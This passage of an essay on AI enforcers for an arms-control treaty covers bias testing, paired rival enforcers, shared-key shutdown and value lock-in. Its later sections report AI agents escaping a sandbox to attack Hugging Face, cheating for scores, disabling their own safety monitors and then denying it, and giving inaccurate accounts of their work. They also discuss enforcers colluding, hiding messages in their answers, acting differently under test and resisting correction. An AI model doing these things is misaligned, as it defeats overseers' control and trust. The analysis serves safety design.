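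Ma and Guo found almost the same pattern in 18 cases from 2005 to 2016. Judges supported their own state, or the state that appointed them, in 31 of 35 votes. In each of the four exceptions, the Court unanimously rejected that state's key claims or upheld its opponent's.

The votes of two national judges usually cancel each other out, so those of the other 13 or so judges matter more. Posner and de Figueiredo found that these other judges favoured states with similar wealth and political systems to their own. Ma and Guo found no significant effect of wealth in the later cases, and the apparent effect of political systems disappeared once they accounted for nationality. The evidence of bias among the other judges is therefore weaker.

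A government can gain a judge's support without giving orders, by nominating someone whose legal views already suit it. An AI enforcer could become biased in the same way, without anyone altering its weights. Suppose a government privately tests ten candidate models and proposes the one that treats it best. If the models' biases average zero but typically vary by 2 percentage points, the chosen model will favour that government by about 3 points.

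Governments' views of the Court have also depended on its rulings. Posner and de Figueiredo recount that many former colonies saw it as a tool of the great powers after it refused in 1966 to rule on South Africa's control of Namibia. When the Court ruled against the United States in the 1980s over its actions in Nicaragua, the United States refused to comply and argued that the Court was political. An AI enforcer's first finding against a great power would probably lead to the same accusation, so the parties should agree on a test of neutrality before the enforcer issues any findings.

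### Which rules carry over to a machine

| Rule for people | Version for an AI enforcer | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions from governments | Run only instructions that both parties have approved | Well, if nobody can add others secretly |
| Secure pay and tenure | Guarantee computing power and electricity for a fixed term | Well |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Publish the builders, funders and sources of training data | Partly, because a list of sources does not reveal their effect |
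| No earlier role in the case | Keep the parties' arguments about the case out of training | Partly, because the model will still have learned from text about both countries |
| Written reasons | Explain every finding | Partly, because the explanation may not describe what produced the finding |
| Right to refuse an inspector | Let a party reject a version of the model | Poorly, because rejecting the only enforcer stops the monitoring |
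| Promise of impartiality | Have the model state that it is impartial | Not at all |

A model's promise is no evidence of how it will behave, because the model has nothing to lose by breaking it, whereas a human judge who breaks a promise can lose a reputation built over decades.

Replacing a biased inspector may be enough to protect a state, but if the same AI model checks every site, its bias affects every site. The 15 judges of the International Court of Justice are meant to represent the world's principal legal systems, and 15 copies of one model would not have that variety.

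Each party's right to appoint a judge could become a right to put its own AI system on a panel of three. But if the two national systems always sided with their own governments, the neutral system would decide every contested case. The panel might ensure that the neutral system received both sides' arguments, but the parties would still have to agree on who built that system.

### An AI arbitrator already in use

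The American Arbitration Association, which administers disputes outside the courts, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. According to Mayer Brown (2025), it was the first time a major arbitration institution had used AI to generate awards, the decisions that end such disputes. The association's own AAA-ICDR launch statement limits the tool to construction disputes between two parties that rely entirely on documents. A case proceeds as follows:

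1. Both parties agree to use the AI arbitrator. If either refuses, the case follows the usual procedure.
2. The parties submit their documents, and the system evaluates the claims.
3. The system drafts an award.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft before it becomes final.

The American Arbitration Association trained its AI system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with help from experts, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke describes the system in *The AI Arbitrator* as a "supervised workflow" rather than a robot judge.

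Its main lesson for a treaty is to start with narrow, similar cases and a human reviewer. But no AI treaty has produced 1,500 rulings for an enforcer to learn from, so its builders would have to invent most of the examples. The association has also left disputes with cross-border elements for later, and a treaty dispute would consist almost entirely of such elements.

Consent is another difference. Companies choose the AI arbitrator for a particular case, whereas a treaty would commit states to accept findings in disputes nobody could foresee. The timing of consent may affect compliance. Ginsburg and McAdams, cited by Posner and de Figueiredo, found that states complied with 86% of the International Court's judgments when they had agreed to submit that particular dispute, but only 60% when the Court's authority came from an earlier treaty. States may also choose to submit disputes they care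 less about winning, so the timing of consent may not explain the whole gap.

### National bias in language models

Researchers can measure a model's national bias by changing only the country in a question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. They gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. All seven showed some bias between countries. They often recommended less escalation and intervention when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain.

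*Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports an experiment closer to what an AI judge would do. Four models rated their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics, producing 192,000 ratings. When the researchers gave no source, the models largely agreed with one another. When they attributed the same statements to a Chinese person, all four models agreed with them less. The drop was especially large in DeepSeek Reasoner, which a Chinese company built.

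A model's bias may therefore not favour the country that built it. An enforcer built by a Chinese laboratory might not favour China, and the parties could not guarantee neutrality by choosing a Swiss laboratory. Neither experiment tested how models judge evidence under a treaty, and newer models may behave differently. The parties would have to measure their own enforcer's bias on the task it would perform.

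### The swapped-names test

It is hard to give a human judge the same case twice with the parties exchanged, because the judge would remember it. A model that keeps no memory between cases can take such a test thousands of times:

1. Experts from both states write 1,000 case files and agree on the right answer to each.
2. They make a second version of every file in which the two states change places.
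3. The enforcer judges all 2,000 files separately and in random order.
4. The testers compare how often it flags each state.

Suppose the enforcer flags state A in 10% of the files and state B in 13%. The average rate is 11.5%, and a standard way to check whether chance could explain the gap is to calculate

z = (0.13 − 0.10) / √(0.115 × 0.885 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 2.1

The gap is therefore 2.1 times the typical random variation. A fair enforcer would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3.5% of the time, so the result is just distinguishable from chance by the usual 5% standard. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 6 points, so the testers should repeat the test with new files before accusing anyone of tampering.

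The calculation treats the two sets of files as unrelated, even though each file in one set has a matching version in the other. Suppose the enforcer flagged 90 files in both versions, 10 only when A was the accused, and 40 only when B was. If names made no difference, the 50 files on which its answer changed should split about evenly. A split of 40 to 10 gives z = (40 − 10) / √50 ≈ 4.2, which is much stronger evidence of bias. The testers should keep the result for each pair, not just the totals.

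Detecting a small bias requires a large test. With the simpler method, testers would need about 15,000 files in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between false-alarm rates of 10% and 11%. A gap that small could still matter. If each state had 5,000 compliant sites and the enforcer checked every site monthly, one state would face about 50 more false alarms a month than the other.

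The enforcer can also treat two states unequally while flagging the same number of files for each. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 files contain a violation, and the enforcer flags 100 files for each state. For A, it catches 95 violations and wrongly flags 5 compliant files. For B, it catches 80 and wrongly flags 20. B's compliant sites face four times as many false alarms, and the enforcer misses 20 of B's violations but only 5 of A's. The testers have to compare both false alarms and missed violations.

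Testers who swap the names of countries in a file to test the enforcer's neutrality would also have to swap languages, places, companies and equipment, and have experts check that both versions were believable. For example, a file about a data centre in Shanghai may be in Chinese, describe Huawei chips and mention a state-owned company. If the testers replaced only "China" with "the United States", the enforcer might flag the file because it no longer made sense. If the treaty allowed the enforcer to consider a state's past violations, the testers would have to swap those histories too.

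Each government could write half of the case files and keep them secret until the test, so the builders could not prepare the enforcer for them. The governments would need to write new files each time the enforcer was updated. Even a perfect score would not rule out a hidden loyalty, because the enforcer could treat both states equally in every case tested and still favour one in a situation the testers had not anticipated.

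## Separate enforcers built by rival states

The swapped-names test cannot rule out a hidden loyalty, so each government might go on suspecting an enforcer that its rival's engineers had helped to build. Each side could instead build its own. Both enforcers would judge every case, and the treaty would attach a consequence only when they agreed:

1. The meters, cameras and declared records send the same evidence to both enforcers.
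2. Each enforcer judges the case without seeing the other's answer.
3. Each sends a signed answer, "violation" or "no violation", to a short program that compares them.
4. If both answers are "violation", the program issues a finding.

The comparison program needs only a few lines of code, so both governments could check all of it. Neither would have to understand how the other's enforcer works.

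Nobody seems to have worked out this arrangement in detail for a treaty, but software engineers have long used a similar method called N-version programming. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and stayed mostly within safety-critical systems, partly because several versions cost several times as much as one. Interest has revived now that language models write code cheaply.

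### What a biased enforcer could do

Requiring both enforcers to agree protects China from a biased American enforcer, because China cannot be penalized unless its own enforcer confirms the violation. But if the Chinese enforcer always cleared China, China could never be found in violation. The United States would therefore still have to trust the Chinese enforcer to judge Chinese sites fairly, though not American ones.

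The example treaty's Executive Council has the same weakness, but an AI enforcer is a somewhat better safeguard than a vote. A government would have to build bias into its enforcer beforehand, when its rival might be able to test for it, and could not decide each case as it arose, as it can when voting.

Other voting rules are possible. The table uses the earlier example, in which an enforcer checks 10,000 sites a month, ten of them in violation, and catches 95% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites. The last two columns show what a single biased enforcer could do. The other columns assume that every enforcer is honest and makes mistakes independently.

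| Rule | Violations found a month | False findings a month | Share of findings that are real | Could it block a true finding? | Could it force a false one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One enforcer alone | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| Both must agree | 9.0 | 1 | 90% | Yes | Only if the other errs too |
| Either suffices | 10.0 | 199 | 5% | Only if the other errs too | Yes |
| Two of three, with a neutral third | 9.9 | 3 | 77% | Only if another errs too | Only if another errs too |

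Requiring two of the three enforcers to agree looks like the best compromise, unless the national enforcers always side with their own countries. The neutral enforcer would then decide every case, as on the panel of AI systems described earlier, and there would again be about 100 false findings a month.

### How much a second enforcer adds

A second enforcer that makes its mistakes independently would confirm about 9 of the first one's 9.5 true alarms and only 1 of its 100 false ones. If it instead repeated half of the false alarms, only about 15% of the confirmed alarms would be real.

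| Share of false alarms that the second enforcer repeats | False findings a month | Share of findings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 | 90% |
| 5% | 5 | 64% |
| 10% | 10 | 47% |
| 50% | 50 | 15% |

A treaty that required 90% confidence for a penalty could tolerate almost no overlap between the two enforcers' false alarms. But the fair comparison is with a single enforcer that has a stricter threshold. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, it could also catch 90% of violations, with about 36 false alarms a month. If the two enforcers share 10% of their false alarms, the pair does much better than the single enforcer. If they share half, the parties would do better to use one enforcer with a stricter threshold and save the cost of the other.

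### Evidence on whether separate systems fail independently

The best-known test of N-version programming is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, and each version ran on the same one million test cases. Most versions were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed on the same input, far more than if failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

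Knight and Leveson limited that conclusion to the problem they had tested. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they complained that some of the critics had misdescribed it. Voting can still be useful, since programs with overlapping faults can be more reliable together than alone. But keeping two teams apart does not guarantee independent errors, because both can make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem.

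Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

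Later tests found even more overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority often outvoted it. Adding a weaker third enforcer could therefore make the findings less accurate.

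These percentages do not directly give the overlap in the table above, because two enforcers that are both wrong always agree when the only answers are "violation" and "no violation". The relevant figure is how often both are wrong about the same case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

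If two enforcers' mistakes had a correlation of 0.77, they would share about 77% of their false alarms, and only about 11% of their joint findings would be real, so the second enforcer would add almost nothing. Even at a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of people, only about 30% of joint findings would be real. These estimates are rough, because errors in a forecast are not the same as false alarms. All three models also came from American companies, and nobody designed them to differ. Rival states that tried to build independent enforcers could probably do better, but no experiment shows by how much.

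The rival states could at least measure how often their enforcers raise the same false alarms. In a test on 10,000 compliant sites, two independent enforcers, each with a 1% false alarm rate, would share about one false alarm. If half of each enforcer's false alarms were also raised by the other, they would share about 50. Such tests become impossible when the systems are very reliable. If each enforcer wrongly flagged one site in 100,000, independent enforcers would both flag the same site once in 10 billion cases, and nobody could run enough tests to confirm that rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

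### Shared data and copied methods

A trick that fools one state's enforcer may also fool its rival's, because two laboratories that never cooperate can still train their models on much of the same text. If a false claim about how a chip works appears on thousands of websites, an American and a Chinese model may both learn it. Laboratories also read each other's papers, start from the same open-weight models and sometimes train on the output of a rival's model.

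Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. After accounting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on one leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the other. One pair from different companies, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. A government that wanted an independent enforcer would have to find out where its rival's model came from, and the builder might not disclose that.

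More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing both enforcers with more accurate ones might therefore reduce the number of mistakes but increase the share that both make.

Governments could try to make the enforcers different on purpose. One could be a language model that reads messages and code, while the other used ordinary software to add up FLOP. The governments could also train them on separate archives, and each could refuse to use the other's models or training data. This would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, since each builder would give up useful material. Neither government should ask its own enforcer to grade the other's, because Kim and colleagues found that a model tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

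### Equipment that both sides have to trust

Sending the same evidence to both enforcers makes their answers easy to compare, but a rigged meter will give both false data. Each state could also install its own meters, but the host would worry about what its rival's devices recorded. Separate enforcers therefore do not remove the need for shared equipment.

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem with the detectors they use on warheads. The host fears that a detector will reveal the weapon's design, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to give the expected answer. Under START I, Baker notes, the host provided some of the inspectors' equipment and checked the equipment they brought. The inspectors could then test the equipment on a calibration standard, an object whose correct reading they knew.

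From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a more ambitious system in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked. Their solution was an information barrier, which takes a detailed radiation measurement but shows only a green or red light. Green means the object meets agreed criteria, such as containing more than a certain amount of plutonium. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the governments never put the system into use.

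In the UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, specialists from Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, jointly designed an information barrier from fairly simple parts. Joint design lets both sides examine the plans, but it does not show that the device used in an inspection matches them. The usual solution is for the host to supply several identical units and for the inspectors to choose at random which one to use and which ones to take apart.

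Suppose there are ten units, and the inspectors use one and take apart five others. If the host has rigged one unit, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it and a 50% chance that they will open it and find the tampering. Rigging more units makes success less likely, because the inspectors are more likely to open one of them. With five rigged units, the chance that the inspectors use a rigged unit and find no tampering is 0.4%.

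The same method would work for power meters and network taps if the inspectors could recognise tampering, but it would not work for an AI model. Every copy of a model is the same, so a hidden loyalty would be in all of them, and examining the weights of one copy might not reveal it.

Computers are also much more complicated than radiation detectors. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* claims that decades of arms control talks never produced a chip design that both the United States and Russia could trust, although each was comfortable with its own. This is an argument for running each enforcer on its maker's own chips and limiting joint equipment to simple sensors.

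### When the two enforcers disagree

If both enforcers in the example are honest and independent, they will disagree on 199 sites a month, and only about one of those sites will be in violation. Taking no action on a split vote is therefore usually right.

The calculation changes if one side suspects bias. Suppose the American enforcer flags a Chinese data centre and the Chinese enforcer clears it. If the Chinese enforcer is honest, the chance of a violation is about 0.5%. If it always clears China, its answer provides no information and the chance remains 9%. In the earlier example, an inspection was worthwhile above about 5%. The United States' estimate would reach that level if it thought the Chinese enforcer was about as likely to be biased as honest.

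A treaty could let a state demand an inspection when the enforcers disagree, but allow a penalty only when they agree. A biased American enforcer could then cause needless inspections in China. A yearly quota, like the 18 inspections that New START allowed each side, would limit these and encourage each government to save its inspections for the most suspicious sites.

Disagreements about the treaty's meaning are harder to resolve, because an inspection will not settle them. If the enforcers interpret "materially advance" differently, they will disagree about every project of a certain kind. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which examines how AI could make institutions last for a very long time, suggests that an institution with several interpreters could settle their differences before anyone relies on an interpretation. The two governments could do this with the agreed test cases, but they would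 still face a deadlock over any project those cases did not cover.

A government could also cause a deadlock on purpose by taking its enforcer offline. If the treaty counted a missing answer as "no violation", a state could block any finding by cutting the power. If it counted a missing answer as agreement, each side would have a reason to attack the other's enforcer. Sending the case to a human panel after a few days would avoid both incentives, as long as neither government could stop the panel from meeting. (Who may shut down an enforcer for good is a separate question.)

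### When the two enforcers work together

If the enforcers favoured each other over the states that built them, requiring them to agree would protect nobody. They could jointly hide a violation or accuse an innocent state, whose own enforcer would confirm the accusation.

In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems that design Consensus-1 form such an alliance while each convinces its own side that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Two enforcers could therefore be cooperating even if they constantly accused each other's makers.

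The essay *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that rival AI systems would rather bargain than fight. If so, they might also rather make a deal with each other than obey governments that could replace them. Letting them inspect each other's weights for sabotage would give them more opportunity to find common interests. This is speculation about systems much more capable than an enforcer would need to be, and a program that only adds up FLOP could not make a deal.

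The governments could make collusion harder by preventing the enforcers from communicating. Even yes-or-no answers could carry a hidden message (in principle, 10,000 of them could encode about 200 words), so neither enforcer should see the other's answers to individual cases. Blocking communication would not stop two similar models from independently reaching the same plan.

Adding monitors does not reliably solve the problem either. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company uses three older AI systems to watch its newest one. Two are too outdated to understand it, and the third is colluding with it.

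The governments could also plant fake violations among the real cases. If two honest, independent enforcers each missed 5% of violations, they would both miss the same 2 or 3 out of 1,000, on average. If they both missed the same 50, something would be wrong, but the test would not show whether they shared a blind spot or were colluding. A capable system might recognise the planted cases. One of the systems in *AI 2027* behaves well during tests because they are shorter and simpler than its normal work. To make the fakes harder to recognise, the governments could build them from complete records of real data centres, changing only the details of the violation.

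## Correcting or stopping a faulty enforcer

If tests show that an enforcer is biased, colluding with another system or wrong, someone has to be able to stop it and repair it. But a government with that power could abuse it by claiming that the enforcer was faulty and switching it off when it expected a finding against it. If nobody can stop the enforcer, the threat of punishment is more credible, but any mistake in its design becomes permanent.

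An off switch weakens deterrence even if it doesn't always work. In the earlier example of an enforcer that detects 80% of violations, a penalty above 25 was enough to deter a violation that would gain the state 100, as long as the penalty always followed detection. If the state could switch off the enforcer before the penalty nine times out of ten, it would suffer the penalty for only 8% of violations, and the penalty would have to exceed 1,150 to deter it.

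A review panel can overturn a single wrong finding, but a fault in the enforcer will keep producing more. How much this matters depends partly on how likely such faults are and how quickly people notice them.

### Faults in advanced AI systems in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had set up the tests so that each AI agent would work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research and reported these figures in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was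 scored.

No human directed the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and identifies four patterns that contributed to it. The agents cheated to get higher scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another.

The attack began on 11 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not flag it until 19 July. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the same behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that behaviour was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several such warning signs.

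In September an OpenAI model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the training run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* in the Russian-language outlet The Insider.

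Also in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised and, in some tests, gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It was also better at completing complex tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The builders of a treaty enforcer would face the same difficulty. To be useful, the enforcer would have to persist when a government obstructed it, but it might then treat an attempt to correct it as another obstacle.

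In early October two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened the systems that monitored them during coding jobs, and one then told a programmer it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not yet know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

These systems were general-purpose agents, not treaty enforcers, and the July tests ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. An enforcer with a narrow job and few tools would have fewer opportunities to exceed its authority. Public information about these events also comes largely from OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from METR's report. But OpenAI owned the models, the computers and the monitoring systems, and still took days to notice one problem and hours to stop another. Two rival governments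 that shared control of an enforcer would probably take longer.

### Whose correction to accept

A corrigible AI system lets the right people stop, retrain or replace it, and does not deceive or work around them. For a company's model, those people are usually the company's staff. But a neutral enforcer has at least two rival overseers, and one of them may want to "correct" it because the enforcer has found a violation.

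The enforcer could accept correction from either party, but then each party could rewrite the enforcer in its own favour. It could instead judge for itself which corrections are legitimate, but a faulty enforcer is a poor judge of whether it has a fault. Alternatively, the treaty could specify who has to approve a change, and the enforcer would accept any change with those approvals and reject all others.

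This is probably the best answer, but it means training the enforcer to resist each of its overseers when they act alone. An enforcer trained to refuse some corrections may also refuse legitimate ones. For example, it might wrongly decide that an approval was forged, or that a government had signed only under threat. The final means of stopping it should therefore not depend on its cooperation.

OpenAI built a system of this kind after the September incident. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop any of them:

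1. Each job receives its own identification number.
2. Before a model produces any output, the software that runs it asks Control Room for permission.
3. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room refuses.

Control Room ends a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, whether or not the model would have obeyed an instruction to stop. Another AI model can order a stop if it detects a problem during training. Control Room acts only after a person or another system decides to intervene, and it doesn't prevent a model from attempting something dangerous. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on who makes the decision to intervene.

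The states that build an enforcer would also have to decide whether other states get a say in correcting or stopping it. If the United States and China build the enforcer but it also monitors India, they might have little reason to correct an error that affects only India.

### Shared keys for two rivals

Under shared-key control, a set number of keyholders must agree before anyone can change or stop the enforcer. Each keyholder signs commands with a secret digital key, and the control system carries out a command only if that command has enough valid signatures.

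Suppose the United States and China each hold a key, and either key is enough to stop the enforcer. If the enforcer detects a forbidden training run in the United States, Washington can stop it before any penalty takes effect. Beijing can do the same if the run is in China, so neither government has much reason to fear being caught.

If the enforcer stops only when both the United States and China sign, neither can escape a penalty by shutting it down alone. But suppose a fault makes it overlook Chinese data centres. The United States would ask for a repair, and China could refuse, claiming that the enforcer was working properly. Both governments would sign only if the fault hurt both of them, or if they feared that it might later.

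Adding a third keyholder, such as Switzerland, and requiring two signatures would break the deadlock. But Switzerland would then decide every dispute between the other two. Each of them would have a strong reason to bribe it, threaten its trade or steal its key. Whichever party stole the key could provide both signatures itself.

The same reasoning works for any number of keyholders. If k of n keyholders must sign to stop the enforcer, a violator that wants to stop it needs k − 1 others to sign too. A party that benefits from a fault and wants to keep the enforcer running needs n − k others to refuse. These two numbers add up to n − 1, so with a fixed number of keyholders, each additional signature required means the violator needs one more ally and the party protecting the fault needs one fewer. Only adding keyholders can make both kinds of abuse harder.

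The table assumes that the two rivals always oppose each other and that any other keyholders are third states.

| Signatures needed to stop the enforcer | Whom a violator must win over | Whom a party that benefits from a fault must win over |
|---|---|---|
| One of two | Nobody | Its rival |
| Two of two | Its rival | Nobody |
| Two of three | The third keyholder | The third keyholder |
| Four of seven | Three of the five third states | Three of the five third states |
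| Five of seven | Four of the five third states | Two of the five third states |

Suppose each third state has a 20% chance of giving in to pressure, and their choices are independent. With three keyholders, a violator has a 20% chance of getting the signature it needs to stop the enforcer. With seven keyholders and four signatures required, that chance falls to about 6%, and a party that wants to keep a faulty enforcer running has the same chance of blocking a stop. Requiring five signatures reduces the violator's chance to below 1% but raises the chance of blocking a stop to 26%.

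Seven keyholders are safer than three only if most of them can resist pressure independently. If all five third states depended on trade with China, they might all give in to a single threat, and the risk would return to about 20%. If each had a 60% chance of giving in to a separate threat, the violator would succeed 68% of the time with seven keyholders and 60% of the time with three. The third states would also need their own experts, since a government that cannot examine the enforcer would have to take one rival's word about whether it was faulty.

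Keys govern only the official way to stop an enforcer. The country that hosts its computers can still cut the power, and an attacker might disable the control system. If Control Room fails, it stops the models' output. This makes sense for a company, where the danger is a running model, but a country violating a treaty might want the enforcer stopped.

The parties could reduce the violator's gain by pausing all large training runs whenever the enforcer stops. If their chips needed digital licences, as in one of the hardware designs described earlier, the authority would stop renewing the licences. A state could then no longer switch off the enforcer and continue its forbidden run. But a state that was behind in AI might welcome a pause that also stopped the leader, so it might disable the enforcer even if it wasn't violating the agreement.

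### Suspending without rewriting

The conflict is less severe if the parties separate the power to suspend the enforcer from the power to change it. Suspension needs to be quick because a faulty enforcer could do a lot of harm while governments debated. Changes are less urgent and more dangerous, since they could introduce a bias that lasts for years. A treaty among seven states might let either of two rivals unilaterally suspend the enforcer for three days, twice a year, but require five states to approve any change to its model or instructions.

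A large data centre could exceed the example treaty's training limit many times over in even six days. The suspension should therefore stop only the enforcer's findings and penalties. Meters and cameras would keep recording so that the enforcer or its replacement could examine the records later.

Suspending the enforcer could also trigger human inspections automatically. If China suspended it, for example, inspectors would visit China's largest data centres within a day, and perhaps American ones as well. This would expose a violator to the scrutiny it wanted to avoid, but do little harm to a government with a real complaint. It works only if the inspectors are already nearby and the host country has agreed to admit them.

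Inspectors can check a data centre much faster than they can explain why an AI system misbehaved. In the Hugging Face case, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. A full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

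The parties should expect a three-day suspension to show whether a forbidden run is under way, but not what is wrong with the enforcer. If the inspectors found evidence of a fault, the neutral keyholders could extend the suspension while human inspectors did more of the monitoring. Someone should also keep a copy of the enforcer's records that the enforcer cannot change.

It may also be unclear whether an alarm about the enforcer is real. In its own research, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Its monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored. A treaty could adopt a similar rule, but a violator would then try to cause an alarm that nobody could dismiss in half an hour. Limiting who can raise an alarm would help, as would continuing to monitor during the pause.

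### Limiting the harm from an error

A fault is easier to correct if the enforcer can take only reversible actions. For example, it might be able to pause chips but not destroy them, and to recommend sanctions but not the use of force. A party whose chips were wrongly paused could restart them and claim compensation. However, the enforcer can still do permanent harm by revealing a secret or by overlooking a forbidden training run until it is complete.

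A delay before a penalty gives keyholders time to find a fault, but it also gives the accused party time to pressure them into suspending the enforcer. The treaty could reduce the incentive to do this by making a suspension apply only to new cases, so that existing findings would stand unless the review panel overturned them. Violators would then have to get the enforcer suspended before they were caught, when they might not know they were under suspicion.

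The enforcer's authority could also lapse unless the parties renewed it. Suppose its power to impose penalties ended every year. If a party blocked the repair of a fault that benefited it, its rival could refuse to renew, so the fault could not last for more than a year. (Whether the treaty itself should expire is a separate question.)

Each renewal gives the parties another chance to escape enforcement. If both had to agree to renew, a state that planned to cheat could refuse and start its forbidden run the next day. A vote of the seven keyholders would be harder to block, but the parties would still compete for the keyholders' support. The parties could also let different powers lapse at different times. Penalties might need renewal every year and monitoring only every ten years, so that a failed vote on penalties would not also end monitoring.

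These limits all depend on people keeping control of something the enforcer needs, such as its power supply or the digital keys that let it pause chips. An armed enforcer that controlled its own computers, electricity and weapons could ignore a suspension or an expired mandate, and might have a reason to if its goals were wrong.

The parties would also have to decide when a repaired enforcer could return to work. OpenAI made a similar decision about an internal model that showed unwanted behaviour during limited use. According to the company's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, it paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. OpenAI could decide all of this alone, but under a treaty, a party that had benefited from the fault could keep demanding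 more tests of the repaired version. It would be safer to agree in advance on the tests that version must pass, such as the swapped-names test and a set of new cases based on the fault.

### Stable copies can preserve a wrong goal

The measures above make an enforcer easier to change. *AGI and Lock-in* is concerned with the opposite problem, how an institution run by AI systems could keep its goals from changing by accident. Among its examples of such a goal is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. An AI system has to keep learning about the world to do its job, and what it learns might gradually change its values, a process called value drift. The essay suggests several ways to prevent this:

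- The institution could frequently reset its AI systems to an earlier state that it had thoroughly tested.
- For an important or unfamiliar decision, it could start fresh copies with the original values and tell them only what they need to know. It could give the copies the evidence in different orders, and if their answers depended on the order, it would know that something was wrong.
- Many copies with slightly different backgrounds could judge a case independently and take a majority vote.
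- Copies that had learned less could supervise the ones doing long tasks and block any catastrophic action.

These methods could work very well against random changes. If each of eleven copies had an independent 5% chance of drifting to the wrong answer, a majority would be wrong only about six times in a million.

These methods do not help if the original goal is wrong, and the better they work, the longer the mistake lasts. Suppose the enforcer's builders accidentally trained it to treat any missing record from a military site as proof of a violation. All eleven copies would make the same mistake, and every reset would restore it. If one copy learned from experience that military records often go missing for innocent reasons, the others would outvote it, and its supervisors might report that its values had drifted.

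*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that the methods for preventing drift also block changes that come from reflection and learning, which many people would want. An institution that was very cautious about drift could even refuse to consider any argument that made its copies disagree. Such an enforcer might never accept that new training methods had made one of its definitions obsolete.

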